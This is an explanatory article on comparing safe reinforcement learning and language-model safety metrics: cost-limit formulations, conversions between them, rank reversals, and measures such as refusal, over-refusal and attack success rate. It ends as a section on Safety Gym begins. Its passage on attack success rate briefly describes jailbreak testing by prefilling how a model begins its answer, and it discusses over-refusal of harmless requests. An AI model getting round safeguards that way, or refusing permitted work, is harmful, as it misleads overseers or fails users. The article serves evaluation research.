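# Comparing AI safety methods that define safety differently: what benchmarks and leaderboards show

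## What a safety score measures

AI safety benchmarks are standard tests for comparing how well different systems or training methods avoid harm. Some evaluate agents, such as robots and simulated cars, that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. In safe reinforcement learning, researchers train these agents to earn reward while keeping a separately measured harm, called the cost, within a limit. Other benchmarks test language models, usually on whether they decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. In both fields, "safe" covers several distinct requirements, so two methods can both be called safe while meeting different ones.

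Suppose two companies each train a robot to carry boxes around a warehouse. Both count a step as unsafe if the robot is within half a metre of a person, and each delivery run lasts 1,000 steps. Robot A brushes past someone on every run, spending exactly 10 unsafe steps each time. Robot B keeps its distance on 98% of runs but jams beside a worker for 900 steps on the other 2%. A's maker promised an average of no more than 25 unsafe steps per run, B's maker promised that no more than 5% of runs would contain any unsafe steps, and both kept their promises. A looks safer in a table of average unsafe steps per run, with 10 against B's 18, but B looks far safer in a table of the share of runs with any unsafe steps, with 2% against A's 100%.

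In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) lists seven notions of safety that researchers use and says that treating safety as a single concept is a common mistake.

### Benchmarks, metrics and estimands

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for running and scoring them. A metric is the number the scoring rules produce, such as the average number of unsafe steps per run. A leaderboard is a table that ranks systems by one metric or by an average of several.

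The estimand is the exact quantity that the evaluator wants the metric to estimate. If a tester watches 50 runs of robot B and averages the number of unsafe steps per run, that average is the metric. The estimand is the average over every run the robot would make in warehouses of that kind. The two can differ widely. Robot B's true average is 18, but the tester has about a 36% chance of seeing no unsafe steps in 50 runs and therefore reporting zero.

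A single score can also estimate more than one quantity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a language model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark (benchmark accuracy) from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). An evaluator may report the same percentage for both, but the margin of error differs because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to account for chance in which questions were included in the test.

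Two scores can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity, or estimand. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a medical analogy. A new treatment is not shown to be better if its two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. Even if both rates are accurate, they cover different periods, and a larger trial would not fix that.

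A leaderboard therefore rests on the assumption that every score in its ranking column estimates the same quantity, and that this quantity is what readers mean by "safe". In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of ten governmental members, advises evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they want to measure, and to apply the same scoring criteria and graders to every model. Following this advice does much to ensure that the scores estimate the same quantity, but it doesn't establish that every developer was trying to improve that quantity. For example, a leaderboard of average unsafe steps would rank robot A above robot B under consistent scoring even if B's maker never set out to limit the average.

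### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually state their problem as a constrained Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions that keeps separate accounts of success and harm. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as an ordinary decision process with a constraint attached. In slightly simplified notation:

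$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, T, r, \rho \rangle \cup \mathcal{C}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. $T$ is the last step, $r$ is the reward function and $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. The constraint $\mathcal{C}$ typically consists of a cost function $c$ and a threshold $d$, called the cost budget.

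The agent is the learner. At each step $t$ it sees the current state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. That choice earns it $r(s_t, a_t)$ in reward and adds $c(s_t, a_t)$ to its running total of cost. Its policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to step $T$. The agent's task is to find the policy that solves

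$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to a limit on cost,}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce.

In the warehouse, the reward might be the number of boxes delivered, and the cost might be 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. Safety Gym, the suite of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei present in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), uses the same 0-or-1 cost by default. A robot there incurs a cost when, for example, it enters a marked hazard area or knocks into a fragile vase.

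A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward, but an agent may accept the penalty if it expects to gain more reward than it loses. Bista gives the example of a −100 penalty for a collision. A separate cost with its own limit keeps the designer's goal distinct from what must not happen.

### Four limits on cost

Four kinds of limit recur in this field. They are not interchangeable, and each suits a different sort of harm.

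An average-cost limit applies to the total cost of an episode, averaged over many episodes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

The average total cost per episode may not exceed the budget, though the total in any single episode may. This is a natural choice for small harms that add up, such as delayed messages on a communications network, where a good hour can offset a bad one. Both warehouse robots meet an average-cost limit of 25. If the cost is 1 in every state listed as unsafe and 0 elsewhere, the same formula limits the expected number of steps the agent spends in unsafe states. Wachi and colleagues consider this limit well suited to robots in hazardous places such as disaster sites.

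A chance constraint applies to the probability of a stated bad event. With $\mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}}$ for the set of unsafe states and $\delta$ for the tolerated probability, its usual form is

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\, s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for at least one } t \le T \,\right] \le \delta$$

A chance constraint allows at most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes to contain any unsafe state, and an episode with one unsafe state counts the same as an episode with a thousand. The constraint fits events that do their damage the first time they happen. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must keep its probability of hitting an obstacle during an episode below a set level. With $\delta$ set to 5%, robot B meets the constraint and robot A breaks it on every run.

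Some researchers attach the probability to the total cost instead, and require that the total exceed a threshold $\eta$ in no more than a fraction $\delta$ of episodes:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t, a_t) > \eta\right] \le \delta$$

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) and *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) both define probabilistic constraints this way. The second paper does so because a policy with a small expected cost can still have a real probability of unsafe episodes.

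An almost-sure limit removes the tolerance altogether:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t, a_t) \le d\right] = 1$$

An almost-sure limit requires every episode to stay within the budget, except for outcomes of probability zero. It suits a resource that can run out. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe an electric car whose total energy use must stay below what the battery holds until the car reaches a charger. They use the car to illustrate cumulative limits in general, but the almost-sure form fits it best, because the battery can run out on one trip even if average use is within the limit. With a budget of 25 unsafe steps, robot A meets the almost-sure limit and robot B does not.

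A per-step limit (researchers also call it state-wise or instantaneous) applies to the cost of each step separately:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\, c(s_t, a_t) \le d_t \,\right] = 1 \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

The cost may not exceed the threshold at any step, and a low cost at one step does not permit a higher cost at another. The threshold $d_t$ can change during the episode. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a road with a changing speed limit, where the cost is the car's speed and $d_t$ is the current limit. They associate a constant threshold with planetary exploration and medical treatment. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) contains a version without probabilities, in which each action has one definite result. A function $h(s)$ is positive whenever state $s$ violates the requirement, and the agent must keep $h(s)$ at or below zero at every step. If the warehouse allowed no unsafe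 steps, both robots would fail.

Wachi and colleagues also describe a milder per-step limit, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s_t, a_t)] \le d_t$ for every $t$. It bounds the average cost at each step across episodes, so a single episode can still exceed the threshold.

### Measures for language models

Evaluators of language models mostly report proportions and averages over a list of prompts $P_1, \dots, P_n$. The model's response to $P_i$ is $R_i$.

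The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer:

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the model declines } P_i\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. A refusal rate is informative about safety when every prompt on the list asks for something nobody should provide, such as working malware. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most studies of jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards) define safety as refusing such prompts.

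Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, and evaluators measure it as the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. It matters most where a refusal can itself hurt someone, for instance when a nurse asks which dose of a drug is dangerous. A model can have high rates of both refusal and over-refusal, so developers may report them separately. Anthropic does so in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for its Claude Sonnet 5 model.

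The rate of harmful output concerns the content of the responses. It needs a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as unsafe. With $J(R_i; P_i) = 1$ when the judge finds response $R_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{rate of harmful output} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

The rate of harmful responses is the natural measure for a service whose operator cares about what users read. It isn't determined by the refusal rate alone, because a model that responds to a question about overdoses with emergency advice has neither refused nor caused harm.

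The attack success rate measures how a system holds up against people who are trying to misuse it. Testers start from a list of harmful goals, such as getting instructions for a phishing website. For each goal they make one or more attempts to elicit the bad output, perhaps by adding a sentence that tells the model how to begin its answer. If $R_{i,k}$ is the response to attempt $k$ on goal $i$, and the testers make $K$ attempts on each goal, then

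$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{k \le K} J(R_{i,k}; P_i)$$

The attack success rate is the share of goals for which the judge accepts at least one attempt as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues call the name misleading because the rate counts goals rather than attacks. With $K = 1$ attempt per goal, it is a one-shot rate. With a larger $K$, it is a best-of-many rate, which estimates a different quantity. Testers often also report a baseline, which is the success rate when they send each harmful prompt once, unaltered.

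Helpfulness is the quality of the model's answers to the people who ask. Evaluators usually average a score $u(R_i; P_i)$ over the prompts, where $u$ might be a person's rating or a mark from a rubric, a written scale with criteria for each level:

$$\text{helpfulness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(R_i; P_i)$$

Whenever a model has a task to perform, a measure of harm should be accompanied by a measure of helpfulness. A model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts and an attack success rate of zero, but it would also have an over-refusal rate of 100% and almost no helpfulness. Wachi and colleagues describe the same tension in training language models from human feedback, where developers try to prevent harmful text while keeping the answers helpful.

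### Quantity, number and timing

Anyone who sets a safety requirement chooses which quantity to limit, what the limit is, and when it applies. These three choices are easy to confuse.

Making a safety threshold stricter doesn't change the quantity it limits. If the warehouse cut its average-cost budget from 25 unsafe steps to 12, robot A would pass and robot B would fail, but the requirement would still be about averages. Interpreting a threshold also requires knowing which quantity it limits. Robot B can easily meet a threshold of 25 as an average but cannot meet it as an almost-sure limit, and a threshold of 0.05 in a chance constraint is a probability rather than a number of unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues supply the costs in Safety Gym but leave the threshold to the human designer.

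Discounting is a less visible source of confusion. Many researchers multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later costs weigh less. An agent that is unsafe at all 1,000 steps of an episode has a total cost of 1,000 without discounting and about 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$, so a budget of 25 is a much looser requirement with discounting.

An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes while it learns, so it matters when the safety limit applies. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by whether they aim to meet the limit only after the policy has converged or guarantee it during training as well. Meeting it only after training may be enough for an agent that trains in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody, but a robot that learns among people needs the limit from the start. An agent that learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded data,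 takes no actions in the world during training and so poses no risk then.

Timing is independent of the quantity. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, impose an average-cost limit throughout training:

$$J_c(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for every } n$$

Here $\pi_n$ is the policy that the agent runs in training episode $n$, and $J_c(\pi_n)$ is that policy's expected total cost. The requirement applies throughout training, but a single episode's cost can exceed $d$ without violating it, because the limit is on expected cost.

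Safety during training and safety after it need different metrics. Ray and colleagues measure the final policy by its average total cost per episode, and training by the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs since training began divided by the number of steps taken. For example, a robot might average 200 unsafe steps per episode for its first 1,000 training episodes and 10 for the next 9,000, with 1,000 steps in each episode. Its final policy averages 10 unsafe steps per episode, which is within a budget of 25. Its cost rate is 0.029 per step, or an average of 29 unsafe steps per training episode, which is over the budget.

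Developers of language models face the same choices, so two 2% limits can cover different behavior and different versions of a model. One developer might limit over-refusal to 2% of harmless prompts in the finished model. Another might limit harmful output to 2% of all responses, and apply the limit to every version that staff use during development.

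## When one definition of safety can be converted into another

Some safety limits can be converted exactly into limits of another kind. Other conversions work in only one direction, and one common conversion tightens the requirement so much that few useful policies may meet it. This matters because benchmarks mix different kinds of limit. If exact conversion were always possible, an evaluator could work out the average-cost budget equivalent to a chance constraint, then test a method built for that constraint against average-cost methods on equal terms.

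The survey by Wachi and colleagues compares seven formulations of safe reinforcement learning and proves three theorems about which formulations can be converted into others. The theorems are useful, but the one about average-cost limits is true in a weaker sense than its wording suggests.

### Seven formulations and three theorems

Any safety limit $f$ divides policies into the set $\Pi(f)$ of those that meet it and the rest, which break it. Wachi and colleagues define two relations between kinds of limit by comparing their sets $\Pi(f)$.

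One kind of limit can be transformed into another if, for every limit $f_1$ of the first kind, some limit $f_2$ of the second kind admits exactly the same policies:

$$\Pi(f_1) = \Pi(f_2)$$

The second kind is a conservative approximation of the first if, for every $f_1$, some $f_2$ admits only policies that $f_1$ also admits:

$$\Pi(f_2) \subset \Pi(f_1)$$

A transformation converts one definition of safety into another without loss. A conservative approximation is safe to use because any policy that passes the substitute definition also passes the original, but the substitute may reject policies that the original allows. There is no limit on how many it may reject, so a substitute that rejected nearly every policy would still count as a conservative approximation.

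The table gives the survey's results in the terms used so far. An "averaged per-step limit" is the milder kind of per-step limit, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s_t, a_t)] \le d_t$.

| Formulation | What the survey proves about it |
|---|---|
| Average-cost limit | Transforms into an averaged per-step limit |
| Limit on the average number of unsafe states visited | Transforms into an average-cost limit, and so into an averaged per-step limit |
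| Chance constraint | Has the averaged per-step limit as a conservative approximation |
| Averaged per-step limit, changing threshold | General form for the first two rows |
| Almost-sure limit | Transforms into a per-step limit with a changing threshold |
| Per-step limit, constant threshold | Special case of the per-step limit with a changing threshold |
| Per-step limit, changing threshold | General form for the two rows above it |

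The formulations in the first four rows concern averages and probabilities over many episodes, while those in the last three concern limits that must hold with probability one. None of the three theorems connects these two groups. Within the first group, the chance constraint has the weakest link to the rest because the survey offers only an approximation for it.

### Replacing a probability with an average

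The approximation rests on a short argument called the union bound. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. In a safe episode $N$ is 0, and in any other episode it is at least 1. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[N \ge 1]$ is therefore never larger than $N$, and averaging both over all episodes gives

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}[N \ge 1] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N]$$

The probability of any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues reach the same result through Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

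$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\, s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \,\right] \le \sum_{t} \mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[ s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}} \right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N]$$

Suppose each episode lasts 1,000 steps and a designer wants at most 5% of episodes to contain an unsafe step. The union bound guarantees this if the average number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.05. The common budget of 25 is 500 times larger. On its own, it does not limit the probability of an unsafe episode, because a policy with 25 unsafe steps in every episode meets it.

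The opposite conversion is just as loose. A policy that meets the 5% chance constraint could be unsafe for all 1,000 steps of each bad episode, so it could average as many as 50 unsafe steps per episode, twice the common budget.

How loose the bound is for a given policy depends on how long its trouble lasts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N] = \mathbb{P}_{\pi}[N \ge 1] \times \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N \mid N \ge 1]$$

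The second factor is the average number of unsafe steps in the episodes that have any. For warehouse robot B, the calculation is 2% × 900 = 18. If no episode had more than one unsafe step, the second factor would be 1 and the union bound would be exact. If violations come in long runs, the bound is much stricter than the chance constraint. A robot that stays unsafe for 600 steps whenever it jams could jam in only one episode out of 12,000 under a budget of 0.05, whereas the 5% chance constraint would allow it to jam in 600 of those 12,000.

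Control engineers have long relied on this inequality. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) describes the traditional approach, which splits the tolerance $\delta$ among the steps and limits the probability of a violation at each one. An even split of a 5% tolerance over 1,000 steps leaves 0.005% per step. The paper notes that this approach can be conservative, and that engineers can make it less so by repeatedly reallocating the tolerance between steps.

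*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to agents that learn without a model of their surroundings. It requires the average share of steps spent in safe states to be at least $1 - \delta/(T+1)$, where $T+1$ is the number of steps. This is equivalent to $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N] \le \delta$. The paper proves that any policy meeting this requirement stays safe for the whole episode with probability at least $1 - \delta$. It also proves that such a policy exists if some policy stays safe with probability at least $1 - \delta/(T+1)$. For 1,000 steps and a 5% tolerance, that means a policy with no more than one unsafe episode in 20,000. This second condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it indicates how safe a policy the task may have to allow before a designer can count on the method to find a solution.

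### What discounting does to the guarantee

Mestres and colleagues used a version of this substitution to train a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their cost function has the tolerance built in:

$$c(s_t) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\delta}{T+1} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is unsafe} \\[2mm] -\dfrac{\delta}{T+1} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is safe} \end{cases}$$

The expected total must be zero or less. Over a full episode the subtracted amounts add up to $\delta$, so without discounting the requirement is again $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N] \le \delta$, and the chance constraint follows. (In training they used a smoothed version of the cost that also discourages the robot from approaching the boundary of the safe set.)

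They found that discounting worked better in practice, but it weakens the guarantee because unsafe steps late in an episode hardly count. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, what they prove amounts to

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}[N \ge 1] \le \delta\,\kappa(\gamma), \qquad \kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1 - \gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\gamma^{T}}$$

The factor $\kappa$ equals 1 without discounting, but with discounting it grows quickly with the length of the episode. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$. The humanoid's episodes lasted 500 steps with a tolerance of 10%, giving a bound of about 3. The drone's lasted 1,000 steps with a tolerance of 5%, giving a bound of about 115. Neither bound guarantees anything, because a probability can't exceed 1.

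The trained policies did much better than that. Mestres and colleagues measured the share of episodes with at least one violation, found low rates, and described their guarantees as loose compared with the safety they achieved. A method that limits an average can therefore do well on a chance-constraint metric, but here the evidence is experimental. To restore the guarantee, a designer can divide the allowance $\delta/(T+1)$ by $\kappa$. For the drone, that would cut the allowance from about 0.005 discounted unsafe steps per episode to about 0.000002.

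Mestres and colleagues state that the two formulations are not equivalent, even without discounting. Any policy that meets the cost limit also meets the chance constraint, but a policy can meet the chance constraint and still exceed the cost limit.

### Counting only the first violation

The union bound is loose because it counts every unsafe step in a bad episode. A cost that counts only the first one removes the slack. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the episode has been safe up to and including step $t$, and 0 otherwise. Then define a flag

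$$f_t = m_{t-1} - m_t$$

with $m_{-1} = 1$. The flag is 1 at the first unsafe step and 0 at every other step, including later unsafe ones. Its total over an episode is 1 if anything went wrong and 0 if nothing did, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} f_t\right] = \mathbb{P}_{\pi}[N \ge 1]$$

Cordiano and colleagues prove this for episodes that never end. An episode can have its first violation at only one step, so the probabilities of a first violation at step 1, step 2 and so on add up exactly to the probability of any violation. Limiting the average total of $f_t$ to $\delta$ is therefore an average-cost limit identical to the chance constraint.

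The conversion works only if the policy can observe $m_t$, because the best action may depend on whether the episode has already become unsafe. Once it has, further unsafe steps don't affect the chance constraint, so a policy that maximizes reward can take them without penalty. According to *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), adding $m_t$ to the state loses no generality, though the agent then has to track one more variable. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) also adds such a variable for episodes of fixed length, and writes the probability of staying safe as the expected value of a binary state variable at the end of the episode.

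In some tasks the memory is unnecessary. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, consider unsafe states that the agent can't leave, such as a two-legged robot lying on the ground after a fall. They assign a cost of 1 for entering such a state and 0 afterwards, and show that the chance constraint is then exactly an average-cost limit with budget $\delta$. Their chance constraint is discounted, so earlier failures count more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start.

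An average-cost method can therefore solve a chance-constrained problem exactly if its cost is incurred at most once per episode. Whether it does depends much more on the cost signal and the state it receives than on the algorithm. Safety Gym doesn't meet this condition by default because it assigns a cost of 1 at every unsafe step. An algorithm trained on that cost solves an average-cost problem, and its score is weak evidence of how it would have done with a cost incurred only at the first violation.

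An exact formulation can still be hard to learn from. Mestres and colleagues also tried giving their algorithm the chance constraint directly, as a yes-or-no result for the whole episode. Learning tended to stall, which they tentatively attribute to the sparse signal. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, say that the gradients needed for a chance constraint are not readily available, and suggest that this may be why researchers usually limit cumulative cost instead. They derive such gradients and prove bounds that favour constraining the probability directly, because this gives a better trade-off between reward and safety than a cumulative limit does. The jamming robot example suggests why, since a budget of 0.05 rejects many policies that a 5% chance constraint would accept, and some of those may earn more reward.

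### Turning a total into a limit on each step

Almost-sure limits convert more cleanly. The trick is to keep a running account of how much of the budget is left. Start with $w_0 = d$ and subtract each cost as it occurs:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - c(s_t, a_t)$$

Costs are never negative, so the balance never rises. If it is still zero or more at the end of the episode, it was zero or more all the way through, which means that no single cost ever exceeded the balance available at that moment. The reverse also holds, and so

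$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t, a_t) \le d \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad c(s_t, a_t) \le w_t \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

The left side limits the total, and the right side limits each step, with the remaining budget as the threshold. With a budget of 25 unsafe steps, the threshold has no effect until the agent has taken all 25. It is then zero, and the agent may not take another unsafe step. Requiring either side to hold with probability one gives the survey's third theorem.

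Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, built a training method on this account. They add the remaining budget to the state that the agent observes, so that the policy can learn to be more careful as the balance runs down. They then replace the ordinary task signal with a large penalty at every step where the balance is negative, and hand the modified task to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that knows nothing about constraints. (Their version also handles discounting, by dividing the balance by $\gamma$ after each step.)

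If the penalty is infinite and the best policy avoids it, that policy is provably also the best one under the almost-sure limit. Real training runs need a finite penalty, so they solve the problem only approximately, and in simulated tests a few episodes still exceeded the limit on the harder tasks. The method also gives no guarantee about violations during training.

The converted threshold varies with the remaining budget, so two episodes of the same policy can have different thresholds at step 500. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023), whose general per-step problem the survey later adopted, assumes that the agent learns the threshold for step $t$ only when it reaches that step. The remaining budget meets this assumption because the agent has seen every cost it has incurred so far. A tester watching a single episode could also compute the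 threshold.

A per-step limit can also be converted into a limit on a total. In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) track the highest cost so far in the episode and count only the increases in it against the agent. If the costs at three successive steps are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, the increases are 0.3, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the highest cost in the episode. Keeping every step's cost at or below 0.5 is therefore the same as keeping the sum of the increases at or below 0.5.

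This equivalence applies to each episode separately and does not hold when the designer averages over episodes. Zhao and colleagues criticize an earlier algorithm, SCPO, because it limits the average of each episode's highest cost, so a policy can satisfy the limit and still have very high costs in a small share of episodes. Their own algorithm limits the average plus a multiple of the variance, which bounds the probability that an episode's highest cost exceeds the threshold.

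### Why averages do not convert the same way

Wachi and colleagues use the same account to transform an average-cost limit into an averaged per-step limit. They take averages on both sides of the per-step condition and obtain

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s_t, a_t)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w_t] \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

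This is correct for any single policy, but the threshold $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w_t]$ depends on the policy, since it is the budget minus the average amount that policy has used before step $t$. The survey's definition of a transformation requires one limit that allows the same policies as the original, and its averaged per-step limit is a list of thresholds that are the same for every policy.

A task with two steps is enough to show that no such list exists in general. At each step the agent can choose an action that costs 1 or an action that costs 0, and the average-cost budget is 1. Consider three policies:

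- The first has average costs of 1 and then 0, for a total of 1, and passes.
- The second has average costs of 0 and then 1, for a total of 1, and passes.
- The third has average costs of 1 and then 1, for a total of 2, and fails.

A pair of fixed thresholds that admits both the first and second policies must allow a cost of at least 1 at each step. It therefore also admits the third policy, which the average-cost limit rejects. No fixed pair admits exactly the same policies as the average-cost limit, so the claimed transformation works only if the thresholds can change with the policy being tested.

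The same example shows that fixed thresholds also fail for an almost-sure limit. That case is easy to fix, because the agent can calculate its remaining budget from the current episode and include it in the state. The average remaining budget, by contrast, would have to be estimated from many episodes of the current policy, and estimated again each time training changed that policy.

Wachi and colleagues (2023) make a related conversion. They say in the main text that typical limits on expected cumulative cost fall outside their general problem, whose per-step limits must hold with certainty. Yet one of their proofs converts a limit on the average number of visits to unsafe states, which is an average-cost limit with a cost of 0 or 1, into this per-step form. It redefines the cost at each step as the probability that the policy is in an unsafe state at that step, and sets the threshold from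 the policy's average number of earlier visits. Both the cost and the threshold depend on the policy, so the objection also applies here.

Fixed thresholds can still provide a conservative approximation. If they add up to no more than the budget, any policy that stays within all of them also meets the average-cost limit. Splitting a budget of 25 unsafe steps evenly over 1,000 steps gives a threshold of 0.025 per step. But that threshold rejects a robot that has to squeeze past people for the first 10 steps of every run and is safe for the other 990, even though its average of 10 unsafe steps is well within the budget. The survey's approximation for chance constraints also still works, because a fixed threshold of $\delta/(T+1)$ on the probability of an unsafe state at each step is enough for the union bound.

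### A worked rank reversal

When a conversion loses this much, the ranking of methods can depend on the limit. In the following example, three policies perform the same task in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each unsafe step has a severity between 0 and 1, and safe steps have a severity of 0.

- Policy A has 20 unsafe steps in every episode, each with severity 0.9, and earns a reward of 15.
- Policy B has no unsafe steps in 95% of episodes and 600 in the other 5%, each with severity 0.9, and earns 18.
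- Policy C has no unsafe steps in 80% of episodes and 100 in the other 20%, each with severity 0.3, and earns 12.

The best policy is the one with the highest reward among those that meet the limit.

| Limit | A (reward 15) | B (reward 18) | C (reward 12) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 25 unsafe steps | 20, passes | 30, fails | 20, passes | A |
| Any unsafe step in at most 10% of episodes | 100%, fails | 5%, passes | 20%, fails | B |
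| At most 25 unsafe steps in every episode | 20, passes | 600, fails | 100, fails | A |
| Severity of at most 0.5 at every step | 0.9, fails | 0.9, fails | 0.3, passes | C |

Each policy is the best under at least one limit. The policies don't change from row to row and every number is exact, so more testing would not show which policy is best overall.

The last row uses severity where the other rows count steps, but using severity as the cost throughout gives the same winners. The average total severity per episode is 18 for A, 27 for B and 6 for C, so with a budget of 25, A still wins under the average-cost limit. In their worst episodes the totals are 18, 540 and 30, so A is still the only policy to meet an almost-sure limit of 25. The chance constraint depends only on whether severity ever rises above zero, so B still wins.

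Adjusting the thresholds doesn't remove the disagreement either. An evaluator who limits the average number of unsafe steps will never select C, the only policy here that avoids severe harm altogether, however strict or lenient the limit is. Any limit that admits C also admits A, which has the same average and a higher reward. Similarly, an evaluator who uses a chance constraint will never select A, because any tolerance that admits A also admits B.

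Averaging can also undo a limit that sounds strict. If the designer limits the average of each episode's highest severity to 0.5, as SCPO would, B passes and wins on reward. Its highest severity is 0.9 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so the average is 0.045. B fails the true per-step limit because of those 5% of episodes.

### Implications that run one way

Some relations between limits need no conversion at all. If a policy's total cost is at most $d$ in every episode, then its average total is at most $d$ as well:

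$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t, a_t) \le d\right] = 1 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

The reverse is false, since Policy C averages 20 unsafe steps but has 100 in one episode out of five. Sootla and colleagues point out that even when every action has a predictable result, a policy can exceed the limit from some starting positions and make up for it from others.

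The table lists several other implications of the arguments above, for episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step.

| A policy that meets this limit | also meets this one | but the reverse can fail |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe steps at all, with probability one | Every limit on the number or probability of unsafe steps | A policy with one unsafe step per episode meets an almost-sure limit of 25 |
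| At most 25 unsafe steps in every episode | Average of at most 25 | Policy C |
| Average of at most 0.05 unsafe steps | Any unsafe step in at most 5% of episodes | Policy B |
| Any unsafe step in at most 5% of episodes | Average of at most 50 unsafe steps | Policy A |
| Average of at most 25 unsafe steps | 500 or more unsafe steps in at most 5% of episodes | A policy with 499 unsafe steps in every episode |

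The last row comes from Markov's inequality, by which the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches $\eta$ is at most its average divided by $\eta$. Here that bound is 25/500. Without further information, an average-cost limit can't guarantee anything stronger about the worst episodes.

The direction of an implication affects which comparisons are fair. A method that meets an almost-sure limit of 25 will always pass a benchmark that limits the average to 25. But the method must stay within 25 in every episode, even when exceeding it would earn more reward, and Wachi and colleagues note that methods with stricter guarantees usually earn less. If the benchmark then ranks the passing methods by reward, a method that limits only the average can rank higher by allowing occasional episodes above 25.

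## Simulated-control benchmarks that score every method by average cost

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually compare methods on a shared set of simulated robot tasks. They usually apply the same test to every method, checking whether its average cost per episode stays within a budget, and then compare the methods that pass on reward. This practice solved a real problem, but the resulting rankings can depend on a cost difference of 0.2 or on a training setting unrelated to safety.

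### Why Safety Gym adopted one standard

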